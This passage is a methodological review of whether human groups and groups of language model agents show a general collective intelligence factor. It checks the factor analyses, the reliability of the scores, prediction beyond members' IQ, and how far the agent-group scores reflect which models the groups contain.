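All the tasks except the two brainstorming ones have answers that a computer could mark right or wrong, so the battery consists mostly of well-structured tasks. Graf-Drasch and colleagues also found one factor on tasks of this kind, so the two results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Groups probably have something like a general level of ability on well-structured tasks. The data from 1,356 groups are good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence about tasks such as negotiating a contract or designing a building.

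### Memory, attention and reasoning

Four years later, Kommol and colleagues, including Riedl and Woolley from the earlier team, analyzed a dataset of the same size and preferred a hierarchical model to a single factor. In that model, the tasks depend on three abilities, which depend on a general factor.

The three abilities are collective memory, attention and reasoning. *Understanding Collective Intelligence* sets out the theory they come from, the Transactive Systems Model, which Woolley had helped to develop. Memory covers how a group keeps track of who knows what, attention covers how members coordinate what they focus on, and reasoning covers how they agree on goals and decisions. A group could be good at one of these and mediocre at another. For example, its members might know which of them understands the accounts but never get around to asking her.

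A worked example shows how the layers fit together. Suppose six tasks measure the three abilities, two tasks each. Every task has a loading of 0.7 on its own ability, and every ability has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. To get the correlation between two tasks, multiply the loadings along the path that connects them:

| Pair of tasks | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
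| Different abilities | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.31 |

All the tasks correlate with each other, but tasks that share an ability correlate more strongly. In each task, the general factor explains 31% of the variance and the shared ability explains another 18%. The remaining 51% is unique to the task or is noise.

A principal component analysis of this battery would give a first component with 46% of the variance and a second eigenvalue of 0.86, which indicates one factor by the usual rules of thumb. Riedl and colleagues could therefore find strong support for a general factor while Kommol and colleagues found a better model in data of the same size. The single factor is a fair approximation, but a large enough sample can show where it doesn't fit.

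In the hierarchical model, c is an incomplete description of a group. Two groups with the same c can have different profiles, and a remedy for poor attention may not help a group whose problem is memory. This meets part of the objection from critics such as Crede, since different things can go wrong in different groups. Under the model, though, the abilities still rise and fall together, so an overall score gives some information about performance on tasks of every kind.

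That last claim is hard to test with exactly three abilities. The general factor has three loadings, which can normally reproduce the three correlations among the abilities perfectly. A hierarchical model therefore fits exactly as well as a model with three correlated abilities and no general factor, unless researchers add further restrictions. Good fit can support the three abilities, but the case for the general factor depends on how strongly those abilities correlate. If the loadings on the general factor in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.8, tasks from different abilities would correlate at only 0.08, and an overall score would mean very little.

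Kommol and colleagues found that the model did especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to develop ways of thinking together. This may be because strangers have not yet learned who knows what. Most laboratory studies use strangers, so the factor structure they find might not carry over to a team that has worked together for a year.

### Checks before reporting one number

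An evaluator should look at the correlations between tasks before the percentage of variance that the first factor explains. In the chat groups, the first factor explained 42% of the variance even though every correlation was negative. The first eigenvalue also has to exceed what chance would produce with the same number of groups and tasks. The evaluator should report the loadings so that readers can see which tasks the score hardly covers.

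To check next whether a few failed groups produce the result, the analyst can remove them and recalculate the correlations. In the example with 4 idle groups out of 40, the correlation would fall from 0.26 to zero. The rule for removing groups should rely on something other than their scores, such as blank answers or very short working times, because removing the lowest scorers weakens genuine correlations too. In tests of AI agents, a crash or an exhausted token budget could have the same effect as an idle group if it affects a team's results on several tasks.

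A one-factor model also needs to be compared with a plausible model that has more factors. The comparison requires a battery that could reveal more than one factor, with at least three tasks for each suspected ability and some ill-structured tasks. Finding one factor in a battery of only puzzles and typing is weak evidence that one factor is enough. The comparison also requires far more than 40 groups.

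Even when one factor is enough, a single group's score may be too imprecise to use. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* mentions that Crede and Howardson found low internal consistency in these batteries, meaning that the tasks agree poorly with each other. For k tasks with an average correlation of r, a standard estimate of reliability is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

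A reliability of 1 means no measurement error. With the average correlation of 0.27 from Riedl's data, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Reliability | 95% margin for one group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | ±1.16 |
| 8 | 0.75 | ±0.99 |
| 10 | 0.79 | ±0.90 |
| 25 | 0.90 | ±0.61 |

With five tasks, a group with an average score could plausibly belong anywhere from the bottom eighth to the top eighth. Two groups would need to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations for an evaluator to say with much confidence which is better. Short task batteries can therefore be precise enough for research on hundreds of groups but too imprecise for choosing between two teams.

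The last check is whether the total score predicts performance on a criterion task done on another day, because the correlation has sometimes been much weaker after a delay. In one sample of 115 student groups included in *g versus c*, c correlated at only 0.11 with marks for a presentation given up to a semester later. The evaluator should also test whether the separate ability scores predict the criterion task better than the total score does. If they are clearly better in a fresh sample of groups, the report should give the separate scores instead of the total.

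## Separating the group from the ability of its members

One objection is that a battery could pass all of these checks and c could still measure only the intelligence of the individual members. People who are good at puzzles tend to be good with words too, so a group with three of them should do well on both kinds of task, whether or not they work well together.

The choice of tasks makes the objection hard to dismiss. Rowe and colleagues point out that every task in the core battery used with Riedl's 1,356 groups, including sudoku and typing numbers, seems to have started out as a task for one person.

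### Averaging alone produces a factor

In a hypothetical study, researchers assign people to groups at random, so one member's ability is unrelated to another's. The members never meet. Each person does every task alone, and the group's score on a task is the average of its members' scores.

Suppose that each task has a variance of 1 among individuals and that any two tasks correlate at r. The covariance, which measures how much two scores vary together, is then also r. For groups of m people:

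variance of a group's score on one task = (m × 1) / m² = 1/m

covariance of a group's scores on two tasks = (m × r) / m² = r/m

The m² appears because averaging divides every score by m. Each sum has only m terms because scores from different people are unrelated, so their covariances are zero. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

correlation between two tasks across groups = (r/m) / (1/m) = r

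Averaging makes groups more alike than individuals, because strong and weak members offset each other. But it shrinks the variances and the covariances equally, so the group size cancels out. With the average correlation of 0.28 from the first 2010 study and groups of three, the figures are:

| | Individuals | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each task | 1 | 0.33 |
| Covariance between two tasks | 0.28 | 0.09 |
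| Correlation between two tasks | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| First component, five tasks | 42% | 42% |

The last row uses the earlier formula, (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, which gives 42.4%. If individuals' results on the same tasks correlated at 0.28, groups with no interaction would therefore produce almost the same percentage as the 43% that Woolley and colleagues reported.

Real groups don't simply average their members, but the result also holds under some other rules. If some members count for more than others, with the same weights on every task, the correlation is still r. If each task goes to whichever member is best at it, the correlation for pairs drops only to 0.22. The factor nearly disappears only under more haphazard rules. For example, if groups of three picked a member at random for each task, the correlation would be 0.09.

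When individuals show a general factor, groups made up of them will normally show one too. Finding a general factor in groups, whether of people or AI agents, is therefore not evidence of an ability that belongs to the group rather than to its members.

### What averaging predicts about members' intelligence

The averaging model does make a prediction that can fail. Because averaging preserves correlations, members' average score on an intelligence test should correlate with the group's total as strongly as one person's test score correlates with that person's total. Suppose the test correlates with each of the five tasks at 0.28, no better than they correlate with each other. Its correlation with their sum is then

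(5 × 0.28) / √(5 + 20 × 0.28) = 0.43

A good intelligence test should do better than that. Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between average intelligence and c across their two studies. With 192 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.29, well below 0.43. In their data, c was not just the average of the members' intelligence scores.

The low correlation between a group's score and its members' intelligence test scores rules out the objection that the group's score is just the average of its members' intelligence. The score could still be the average of something else the members brought, such as typing speed, fluency in English or willingness to work hard for strangers, none of which an intelligence test measures very well.

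### Incremental prediction

The more useful question is whether c predicts performance on a new task once members' ability has been taken into account. Psychologists call this incremental prediction. In a regression with two predictors, the weight of c depends on three correlations:

weight of c = (A − B × C) / (1 − C²)

Here A is the correlation between c and the new task, B is the correlation between members' average intelligence and the new task, and C is the correlation between c and members' average intelligence. For checkers, this gives (0.52 − 0.18 × 0.19) / (1 − 0.19²) = 0.50, which matches the published 0.51 apart from rounding. Members' average intelligence alone accounts for 3% of the variation in the checkers results, and adding c raises this to 28%.

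This is the best evidence in the 2010 paper that c is more than members' intelligence, but it assumes that the intelligence test measures ability well. If the test is noisy, controlling for its scores removes only part of the effect of members' ability, and the analysis attributes the rest to c.

In a hypothetical case where only the members' ability matters, that ability correlates at 0.5 with the score on the new task, 0.8 with c and 0.6 with the intelligence test. A regression of the new task score on c and the test would give c a weight of 0.33 and the test a weight of 0.14. The group would appear to have an ability of its own, even though c only measures the members' ability better than the test does.

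In that case, though, c and the test would correlate at 0.48. The checkers study found a correlation of 0.19, so a noisy test isn't a very convincing explanation for that result, unless the test also missed the abilities that mattered.

Unequal participation could also favor c over average intelligence as a predictor. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) note that averaging members' intelligence scores gives equal weight even to those who hardly take part. The group's results, however, depend on the members who did the work. If the same person takes over both the battery and the checkers game, c will predict the checkers result better than the average does, even though one individual's ability explains both.

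### Bates and Gupta's opposite result

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2017) tried to replicate the 2010 findings in three studies with 312 people. They concluded that members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group performance. When they combined two of the studies in a more rigorous model, the figure was indistinguishable from 100%.

They used a structural equation model with two parts. The first is the one-factor model described earlier. The second treats the factor as an outcome and estimates how much of it the members' average IQ explains. A predictor can also have a separate path to a single task, so the model can distinguish something that helps groups in general from something that helps them with, say, word puzzles.

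The percentages describe the factor, not the raw scores. In the two combined studies, the factor explained about 37% of the variance in an average task, according to the loadings in *g versus c*. So even if IQ explained the whole factor, nearly two-thirds of the variance in an average task would be specific to that task or noise.

Bates and Gupta attribute the conflict with the 2010 result partly to method, since Woolley and colleagues used ordinary regression. A structural model gives higher figures because it separates the factor from the noise in the tasks, but the adjustment is far too small to reconcile the two results. Five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28 have a reliability of 0.66. Dividing Woolley's observed correlation of 0.15 by the square root of that reliability, 0.81, removes the noise and gives about 0.19, which corresponds to only 3% of the factor's variance. An 80%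 share would require a correlation of 0.89.

The data themselves must therefore differ, and the tasks may be one reason. Some of the strongest correlations in Bates and Gupta's studies were between tasks that resemble parts of an intelligence test. Filling in missing letters correlated at 0.80 with a word fluency task and at 0.64 with visual pattern puzzles. Scores on a battery like that will track IQ more closely than scores on one that includes moral reasoning and a shopping trip.

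The tasks can't fully explain the difference between the studies, however, because the first 2010 study also used visual pattern puzzles. Members solved half the items of a standard puzzle test alone, and the groups solved puzzles from the same test. The members' average score correlated with the group's score at only 0.19. In the 29 groups that Rowe and colleagues tested, members' average IQ correlated with the group's score on similar puzzles at 0.69. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly −0.13 to 0.47 and 0.43 to 0.84, barely overlap. People's skill at these puzzles should matter when they solve them together, so the low correlation in the 2010 study needs explaining more than the high one.

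Bates and Gupta's samples were small, with 26, 40 and 40 groups. A very strong relationship shows up easily even in small samples, although the model's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish 80% from 100%. Weaker relationships are easier to miss, so the sample sizes are more of a problem for Bates and Gupta's findings that the share of women, equal turn-taking and members' social sensitivity were not significantly related to the general factor.

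Reviewers were concerned that Bates and Gupta's study had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Bates and Gupta replied that they had enough power to detect the effects reported in 2010. This is only partly true for social sensitivity. Woolley and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.26 between social sensitivity and c, and a sample of 80 groups has about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation that size, below the usual target of 80%.

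### The two meta-analyses

Rowe, Hattie and Hester pooled the available evidence in *g versus c*. Their first meta-analysis covered nine criterion tasks in eight samples, with 857 groups. The tasks included checkers, student projects and learning in a team video game. The average correlation between c and performance was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). The second meta-analysis covered five samples with 366 groups and found an average correlation of 0.06 between members' average IQ and performance (interval −0.08 to 0.20).

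The authors give several reasons for caution about this result, which seems to show that c predicts something IQ does not. All but one of the samples in the first meta-analysis came from Woolley and her colleagues, the only researchers to have fully replicated the factor. The results also varied widely, and sampling error could not explain about 87% of that variation, so 0.26 may not be a good guide to any particular task.

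Only four studies controlled for members' IQ. Around 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect correlations of the expected size. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with the usual 80% power takes 84 groups.

The 0.06 also conflicts with three earlier meta-analyses of IQ and group performance, which give an average correlation of 0.28, outside the interval around 0.06. Rowe and colleagues later warned that an estimate from five samples is unlikely to be reliable. In at least one of the studies, many members may have scored near the top of the intelligence test, which would hide differences between them. Averages also hide the spread within a group. Members with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 have the same average as members with 114, 115 and 116, but the first group has someone who could complete a difficult task for the group.

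The overlap between IQ and c also depended on who did the research. The average correlation was 0.10 in the samples from Woolley and her colleagues and 0.32 in two independent samples, which did not include Bates and Gupta's. This matters a great deal for incremental prediction. The table below keeps the correlation between c and the criterion task at 0.26 and changes the other two correlations:

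| Source of the assumptions | IQ with c | IQ with criterion | Weight of c | Weight of IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in *g versus c* | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Independent samples and earlier meta-analyses | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Bates and Gupta's 80%, with task noise, and earlier meta-analyses | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The figures come from different samples, so these weights are only a rough guide. Still, c has some weight in every row, even where it overlaps heavily with IQ. The claim that it predicts far better than IQ holds only in the first row. In the other two, an ordinary intelligence test would work about as well and is cheaper.

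The student grades collected by Rowe and colleagues fit the second row fairly well. Marks for group assignments correlated at 0.40 with the students' own IQ scores and at 0.47 with the group battery. With 30 students, that difference is too small to mean anything. The researchers reported the two correlations separately, so it is unclear how much either measure would add to the other in predicting marks.

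### Ability, confidence and social sensitivity in pairs

The strongest recent evidence that members' ability matters comes from *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, in which Blanchard and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs of Australian psychology students, most of them strangers. The researchers chose tasks with one right answer from an established model of individual intelligence instead of McGrath's circle.

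The pairs picked the DVD player that best matched a customer's preferences, solved short arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, and completed visual pattern puzzles. A fourth task, on Australian geography, was too unreliable to keep. For the puzzles, each person first worked alone on half of the items, then the pair worked on the other half.

The members' average score on the individual puzzles correlated with the pair's c at 0.65, more than four times as high as the 0.15 from 2010. Blanchard and colleagues then entered several predictors into one regression, together with controls for personality, working memory and the number of women:

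| Predictor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Members' intelligence | 0.33 |
| Members' confidence in their own answers | 0.32 |
| Members' social sensitivity | 0.22 |
| Unequal speaking turns | 0.08 (not significant) |

Together, the predictors explained 60% of the variance in c. Confidence contributed as much as intelligence, even though both scores came from the same puzzles. With the other predictors held fixed, pairs of women scored about half a standard deviation lower than pairs of men, whereas groups with more women did better in the 2010 studies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that their tasks may slightly favor men.

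The 0.65 is probably somewhat inflated, because the same puzzle test supplied both the intelligence score and part of c. On the other two tasks, people answered each question alone just before answering it again with their partner, so each pair began with two finished answers. Interaction may also matter less between two people than among five. The study shows that ability predicts c on well-structured tasks, but the researchers did not test whether c predicts performance on a further task beyond what ability predicts.

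The result for social sensitivity is more interesting because Blanchard and colleagues replaced the test used in the 2010 studies, Reading the Mind in the Eyes. In that test, people see only the eye region of a face and choose from a list the mental state it expresses. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that many healthy adults score close to the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart, and that scores on the test's items often correlate weakly with each other. The test also measures several things at once, including empathy and vocabulary.

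If people with a larger vocabulary score higher on the eye test, its correlation with c may partly reflect verbal ability. Bates and Gupta found that the test had an effect on only one task, completing words, where one would expect vocabulary to help.

In the replacement test, the top and bottom halves of a face show different emotions, and people name the emotion in one half. Scores on this test still predicted c after the researchers controlled for intelligence. Social sensitivity therefore probably helps groups, and the 2010 finding was not only an artifact of vocabulary.

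But social sensitivity is also a trait of individuals. A group may do well because each member is perceptive, just as it may do well because each member is clever. So even if social skill fully explained c, that would not make c a property of the group itself.

### What a decisive study would need

A fairer comparison would give individuals and groups parallel versions of the same tasks, as Rowe and colleagues recommend. They describe a simulation by Crede and Howardson in which, after accounting for members' scores on the same tests, no common variance remained for a group factor to explain. This result comes from simulated groups, not real ones, but it shows that evidence for a group factor could depend heavily on which tasks are used to measure members.

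The individual tests would then cover typing and brainstorming as well as reasoning, so the researchers would no longer credit c with the effects of individual skills that an intelligence test misses. They would also need to record who did the work.

Such a study would need about 220 groups to have 80% power to detect what c adds, under the assumptions in the second row of the table of weights, where c overlaps moderately with IQ. The largest sample in the meta-analysis of members' IQ had 152 groups.

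## Extracting the factor from groups of language model agents

Groups of AI agents should be much easier to study than groups of people. Researchers can run hundreds of them without recruiting anyone. An agent also starts each test with an empty context, so it can take the same tasks alone and in a group without practice or fatigue affecting the results. In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 108 groups of agents. They report one strong factor, which they call the artificial collective intelligence (ACI) factor, and they use it to design better teams.

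### The groups and their tasks

The groups use eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GLM, InternLM 20B, Gemma 27B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B, where B means billion weights). These models are old (GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Qwen2.5 from 2024), so the results may not carry over to the far stronger models of late 2026.

Each group has three, five or eight agents, who debate for two or three rounds. The network determines whose answers each agent can read. In a full network, every agent sees every other agent's answer. In a star, one central agent exchanges answers with all the others, who don't see each other's. In a random network, agents are connected at random.

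| Network | Groups | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 38 | 32 groups of copies of one model (three or five agents), 6 mixed groups of five |
| Star | 30 | Mixed groups of five |
| Random | 40 | 20 mixed groups of five, 20 groups with all eight models |

After the last round, the program takes a majority vote. Voting doesn't work for code or prose because no two answers are identical, so for those tasks the program picks the answer whose wording is most similar to the others.

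The five tasks come from public benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models:

- **Commonsense:** multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro)
- **Math:** competition-style problems (MATH)
- **Game:** naming a valid chess move after a given series of moves (from BIG-Bench)
- **Coding:** short functions that have to pass a set of tests (HumanEval)
- **Writing:** sentences that use all of 20 to 30 given concepts (CommonGen-Hard)

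A computer can score every task in the battery, including the writing task, where the score is the percentage of concepts that the text includes. The tasks are therefore relatively well structured, and studies of people have usually found a single factor for such tasks too. None of the tasks requires a group to negotiate or to combine facts that only some members have.

### The reported results

The results show all the usual signs of a general factor. Task scores correlate at 0.55 on average, about twice the 0.28 in the first study by Woolley and colleagues, and the first component accounts for 66.3% of the variance. The one-factor model has a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.967, above the usual threshold of 0.95. Zhou and colleagues scaled the scores like an IQ test, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

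To test whether ACI predicts performance on new tasks, they left out each of the five tasks in turn and computed the factor from the other four. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate that factor from group features such as the members' ability and network. The estimates' correlations with results on the left-out task ranged from about 0.5 to more than 0.8, and the estimates predicted those results better than a plain average of the group's results on the other four tasks.

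Zhou and colleagues conclude that ACI captures something beyond that average, but the comparison is a little unfair to the average. A forest estimates each group's score from similar groups, which smooths out some of the luck in individual results, while the plain average is not smoothed. Applying the same forest to the average would show whether the factor itself adds anything. In the checkers study, the unweighted sum of the task scores predicted just as well as c.

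The most practical result concerns design. GPTSwarm and G-Designer are two existing methods that search for a good network of agents for a given task. They tend to overfit, meaning that they settle on a network that suits the training tasks and does worse elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues changed what the methods maximize:

value of a network = performance on the training tasks + λ × predicted ACI

Here λ sets the weight of the predicted ACI. They applied both methods to a team of all eight models and tested the resulting networks on a task left out of training. Predicted ACI improved results in all ten comparisons, by 1.1% to 12.3%. The largest gain was in math with GPTSwarm, where accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The median gain was about 2.5 percentage points.

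Improvement in all ten cases is encouraging, but most of the gains are small and reported without margins of error. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a two-point gain is about three problems. The team also always had the same eight members, so predicted ACI could only help by arranging them better. A good baseline would be a simple rule that gives the strongest models the most connections, since it might have achieved the same gains without any general factor.

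### A strong factor that fits poorly

The published correlations make it possible to check the factor analysis. The recalculated figures here and in the following subsections do not come from the paper.

The share of variance holds up. The first component of the correlation table accounts for 66.4%, the reported figure apart from rounding. The fit does not hold up so well. Zhou and colleagues report a chi-square of 30.6. A one-factor model of five tasks has five degrees of freedom, and refitting it to the published correlations with 108 groups gives a chi-square of about 31, so these are almost certainly the values behind the reported figure. The RMSEA is then

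√((30.6 − 5) / (5 × 107)) = 0.22

The refit's RMSEA is well above 0.08, which counts as mediocre. RMSEA can be erratic with so few degrees of freedom, but chance is unlikely to explain this value. If a one-factor model were exactly right and the groups were independent, a chi-square this large would occur in about one in 90,000 samples. The refit also gives a CFI of about 0.93 instead of 0.967, just below the usual cutoff.

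The eigenvalues suggest that this may be because the tasks also measure a second ability. The first eigenvalue is 3.32 out of a total of 5, which leaves 1.68 for the other four components. If those reflected only noise and unrelated quirks of the tasks, each would have an eigenvalue of about 0.42. The second component has 0.93, more than half of what remains, though this is just below the Kaiser criterion's cutoff of 1. The leave-one-out results also hint at a second ability, since the correlations exceeded 0.6 for commonsense, math and coding but not for the chess and writing tasks.

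The general factor still explains two-thirds of the variance, so a single score summarizes these groups reasonably well. But a one-factor model fails the test here that it passed in the two 2010 studies of people. This difference doesn't show that human groups are simpler, because the correlations in those studies were weaker, which makes a one-factor model harder to reject.

### Eight models behind 108 groups

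All these statistics treat the 108 groups as independent, but they are 54 networks, each included once with two rounds of debate and once with three. The extra round makes little difference, since the two scores correlate at 0.99 across networks and differ by 1.8 points on average. Counting each network once halves the sample and lowers the RMSEA only slightly, to 0.20.

The repeats are a bigger problem for prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on half of the groups and used it to predict the ACI of the other half. It explained over 80% of the variance, which they take as evidence that the model generalizes to unseen groups. But if the split was random, about half of the test groups have the other version of the same network in the training half, so the forest was trained on almost the right answer for them. The standard remedy for this leakage is to keep both versions of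 a network on the same side of the split.

Even if the twins were kept together, the same eight models would appear on both sides of the split. A forest that has learned that Qwen 72B is strong and GLM is weak can predict most groups fairly well without any information about teamwork. Each person in the 2010 studies belonged to only one group, whereas Qwen 72B is in 56 of the 108 groups here.

How much this matters depends on how many independent cases the groups are worth. The formula from Braeken and van Assen gives the share of variance that the first component could reach by chance if the five tasks were unrelated:

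| Independent cases | Chance limit for the first component |
|---|---|
| 108 (every group) | 30% |
| 54 (every network) | 34% |
| 8 (every model) | 64% |

The observed 66% is far above chance with 108 or 54 cases, but barely above the limit with eight, when a correlation between two tasks would have to reach 0.71 to be significant. The true number of cases is in between, because the networks differ in ways that their members don't explain, though it is close to eight for the groups made of copies.

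### The score mostly follows the model

The paper gives the ACI of every group. These are the scores of the groups made of copies of one model, averaged over two and three rounds:

| Model | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 53.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| InternLM 20B | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 107.6 | 110.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 113.0 | 113.9 |
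| Qwen 72B | 116.7 | 120.5 |

Going from three copies to five adds about 4 points on average, while switching from GLM to Qwen 72B adds about 60. Among these 32 groups, the choice of model accounts for 98% of the variance in ACI.

Zhou and colleagues also tested each model alone and extracted a general factor from those results. For groups made up of copies of one model, the ACI correlates at 0.99 with that model's solo score, which therefore accounts for about 98% of the variance. Testing these groups costs more than testing the model alone and adds little information.

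All 56 mixed groups of five scored below five copies of their strongest member. The comparison is not at equal cost, since copies of a large model are expensive to run. Zhou and colleagues suggest in their discussion that progress toward human-like AI may depend less on individual ability than on efficient collaboration. That is hard to reconcile with their scores, because the best way to raise a group's ACI in this study was to replace its weaker members with more copies of the strongest one.

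### Skill congruence

The suggestion about collaboration rests on another analysis, in which Zhou and colleagues ranked the features of a group by how much they help predict ACI. The strongest predictor was skill congruence, which is high when the more capable agents have more connections. They count skill congruence as part of the collaboration process and conclude that this process matters most, as Riedl and colleagues had found for people.

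Skill congruence compares differences in agents' ability with differences in their number of connections, so it is undefined when all agents are the same in either respect. Agents all have the same number of connections in a full network and the same ability in a group of copies. Congruence is therefore undefined for at least the 38 groups with full networks, more than a third of the sample, and the paper doesn't explain what value they received.

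This could distort the ranking. The 38 full-network groups have an average ACI of 91, because most of them are copies and many of the copies are weak models. The other 70 groups average 105. If all 38 got a zero for congruence, some of its importance might come only from identifying the full networks, since a feature that did nothing else would account for about 18% of the variance in ACI. Leaving the 38 groups out would avoid the problem, but then the ranking would apply only to the star and random networks.

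The star networks give better evidence that congruence matters, since they come close to a controlled experiment. Zhou and colleagues took the same five models and changed only which one was in the center. Here is one set, averaged over two and three rounds:

| Model in the center | ACI |
|---|---|
| InternLM 20B | 86.8 |
| GLM | 90.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 92.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 97.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 109.1 |

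Every row has the same members, so apart from a few points of noise, the 22-point range must come from their arrangement. The same five models scored 97.4 in a full network, which has more connections and costs more to run. This result is useful to a designer who has to work with a mixed team.

This probably happens because every outer agent sees only the central agent's answer. If the central agent is strong, the others can adopt its answer and the majority vote then returns it, but a weak central agent's mistakes spread in the same way. The arrangement helps by making the group behave more like its best member, Qwen 32B, and a group of five copies of Qwen 32B scores higher still, at 113.9.

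"Process" also means something different here than in studies of human groups. Riedl and colleagues measured what group members did during the tasks, such as how much effort each one made. Zhou and colleagues calculate their features from the design alone, before any agent runs, and use the number of connections as a proxy for how much an agent contributes. These features take little computation, but they describe only who could influence whom, not who did.

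### General factors in single models

Several studies have found a strong general factor in language models working alone. This matters because averaging by itself passes a general factor on from members to groups.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, close to the 66.3% that Zhou and colleagues later found in groups. The two studies used different tests, so the match is partly a coincidence, but a share of this size is about what one would expect from groups that added nothing to their members' abilities.

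The fit was similar too. A one-factor model fitted badly, with a Tucker–Lewis index (similar to the CFI, with the same 0.95 threshold) of 0.81. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading, and allowing three pairs of very similar tests to correlate separately. Some tests overlapped extremely closely, such as US history and European history, whose scores correlated at 0.97.

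Another early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, including comprehension and reasoning. More recent work has mostly supported a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The study treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

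Researchers disagree more about what the factor is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely reflects model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so size alone would make test scores correlate. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Most of the correlation remained, so size explains only part of it. Training data and methods also vary between models, and better training probably helps on many tasks.

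The factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at major models released between 2019 and 2025. Across the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Newer models do better on every benchmark, which inflates the correlations. After Krakauer removed this trend, the share fell to 77%.

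The share of variance varied even more across periods on four benchmarks, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on. The last period had only four models, too few to conclude that there was a real change, but the difference shows how easily the share can shift with the sample. Krakauer also points out that models are not independent draws from a population, because developers build each one to improve on earlier ones and train them on overlapping text.

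### What happens among copies of one model

The 108 groups don't represent any natural population of AI teams either. Zhou and colleagues chose the eight models and how many groups each would appear in. They acknowledge that they tested only one method of collaboration and only groups of fewer than ten agents. The agents also had no special roles or tools. A sample with fewer weak models, or fewer groups of copies, would have given a different share of variance.

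A rough calculation shows how different. The 32 groups of copies contain the weakest groups and most of the strongest, and they account for 75% of the variance in ACI. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 15 to 7.5, so the variance falls to a quarter. Suppose that what the tasks share shrinks in proportion, while the part specific to each task stays the same. With v as the remaining fraction of the shared variance, the expected correlation between two tasks is

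r = 0.55v / (0.55v + 0.45)

Among groups made of copies of the same model, the standard deviation is only 3.3, which makes v about 0.05. The formula then gives:

| Sample | Standard deviation of ACI | Expected correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 108 groups | 15.0 | 0.55 | 64% |
| The 76 mixed groups | 7.5 | 0.23 | 39% |
| Copies of one model | 3.3 | 0.06 | 24% |

The last figure is close to the 20% baseline for unrelated tasks, so the factor could almost vanish among teams of copies. These are not measured correlations, and the specific part would probably shrink too, making the drop smaller. But if differences between models produce most of the factor, most of it should disappear when every team uses the same model.

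Many designers have already chosen a model and want to know whether one way of organizing its copies is better than another on every kind of work. The ACI factor is little help with this question because nearly all its variance comes from the choice of model.

A smaller general factor might still exist among copies. Five copies scored higher than three for seven of the eight models, perhaps because a larger vote cancels more random errors on any task. The groups in this study differed only in the number of copies and rounds, and differences in roles, tools or instructions could produce larger gaps between groups. A study would have to vary these deliberately to find out whether they help on all tasks or only on particular ones.

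### A sound replication

A replication should separate two questions that the 108 groups mix together. To find out whether groups of different models have a general factor, researchers should use many models and keep the network fixed. To find out whether some designs are generally better, they should keep the model fixed and vary the design, then repeat the study with several other models.

The comparison between models needs far more than eight language models. About 24 independent ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.55 between two tasks, and comparing one-factor and two-factor models of the scores would take a hundred or more. Public collections contain thousands of language models, but many are slight variations of each other. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model should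 probably be treated as related, not as two independent cases.

To test prediction, researchers should remove every group that contains a given model, train on the rest, and predict the removed groups. The design of Zhou and colleagues makes this hard. Removing Qwen 72B leaves 52 groups, and the 20 groups that contain all eight models can never be in the training set. A random forest also can't predict a score higher than any in its training set. Without Qwen 72B, the highest ACI in that set is 114.3, so the forest would underestimate the five copies of Qwen 72B, which scored about 120. A method that can extrapolate would be better, since the goal is to judge models that don't exist yet.

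**Repeat every run.** Zhou and colleagues set the models to produce varied answers, so the same group would get a somewhat different score on another attempt. Repeated runs show how reliable each score is. Reliability limits how strongly two tasks can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Copies of one model differ little in ability, so much of the variation in their scores may be noise. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.15. A researcher could then conclude that copies have no general factor when the tests were too noisy to show it.

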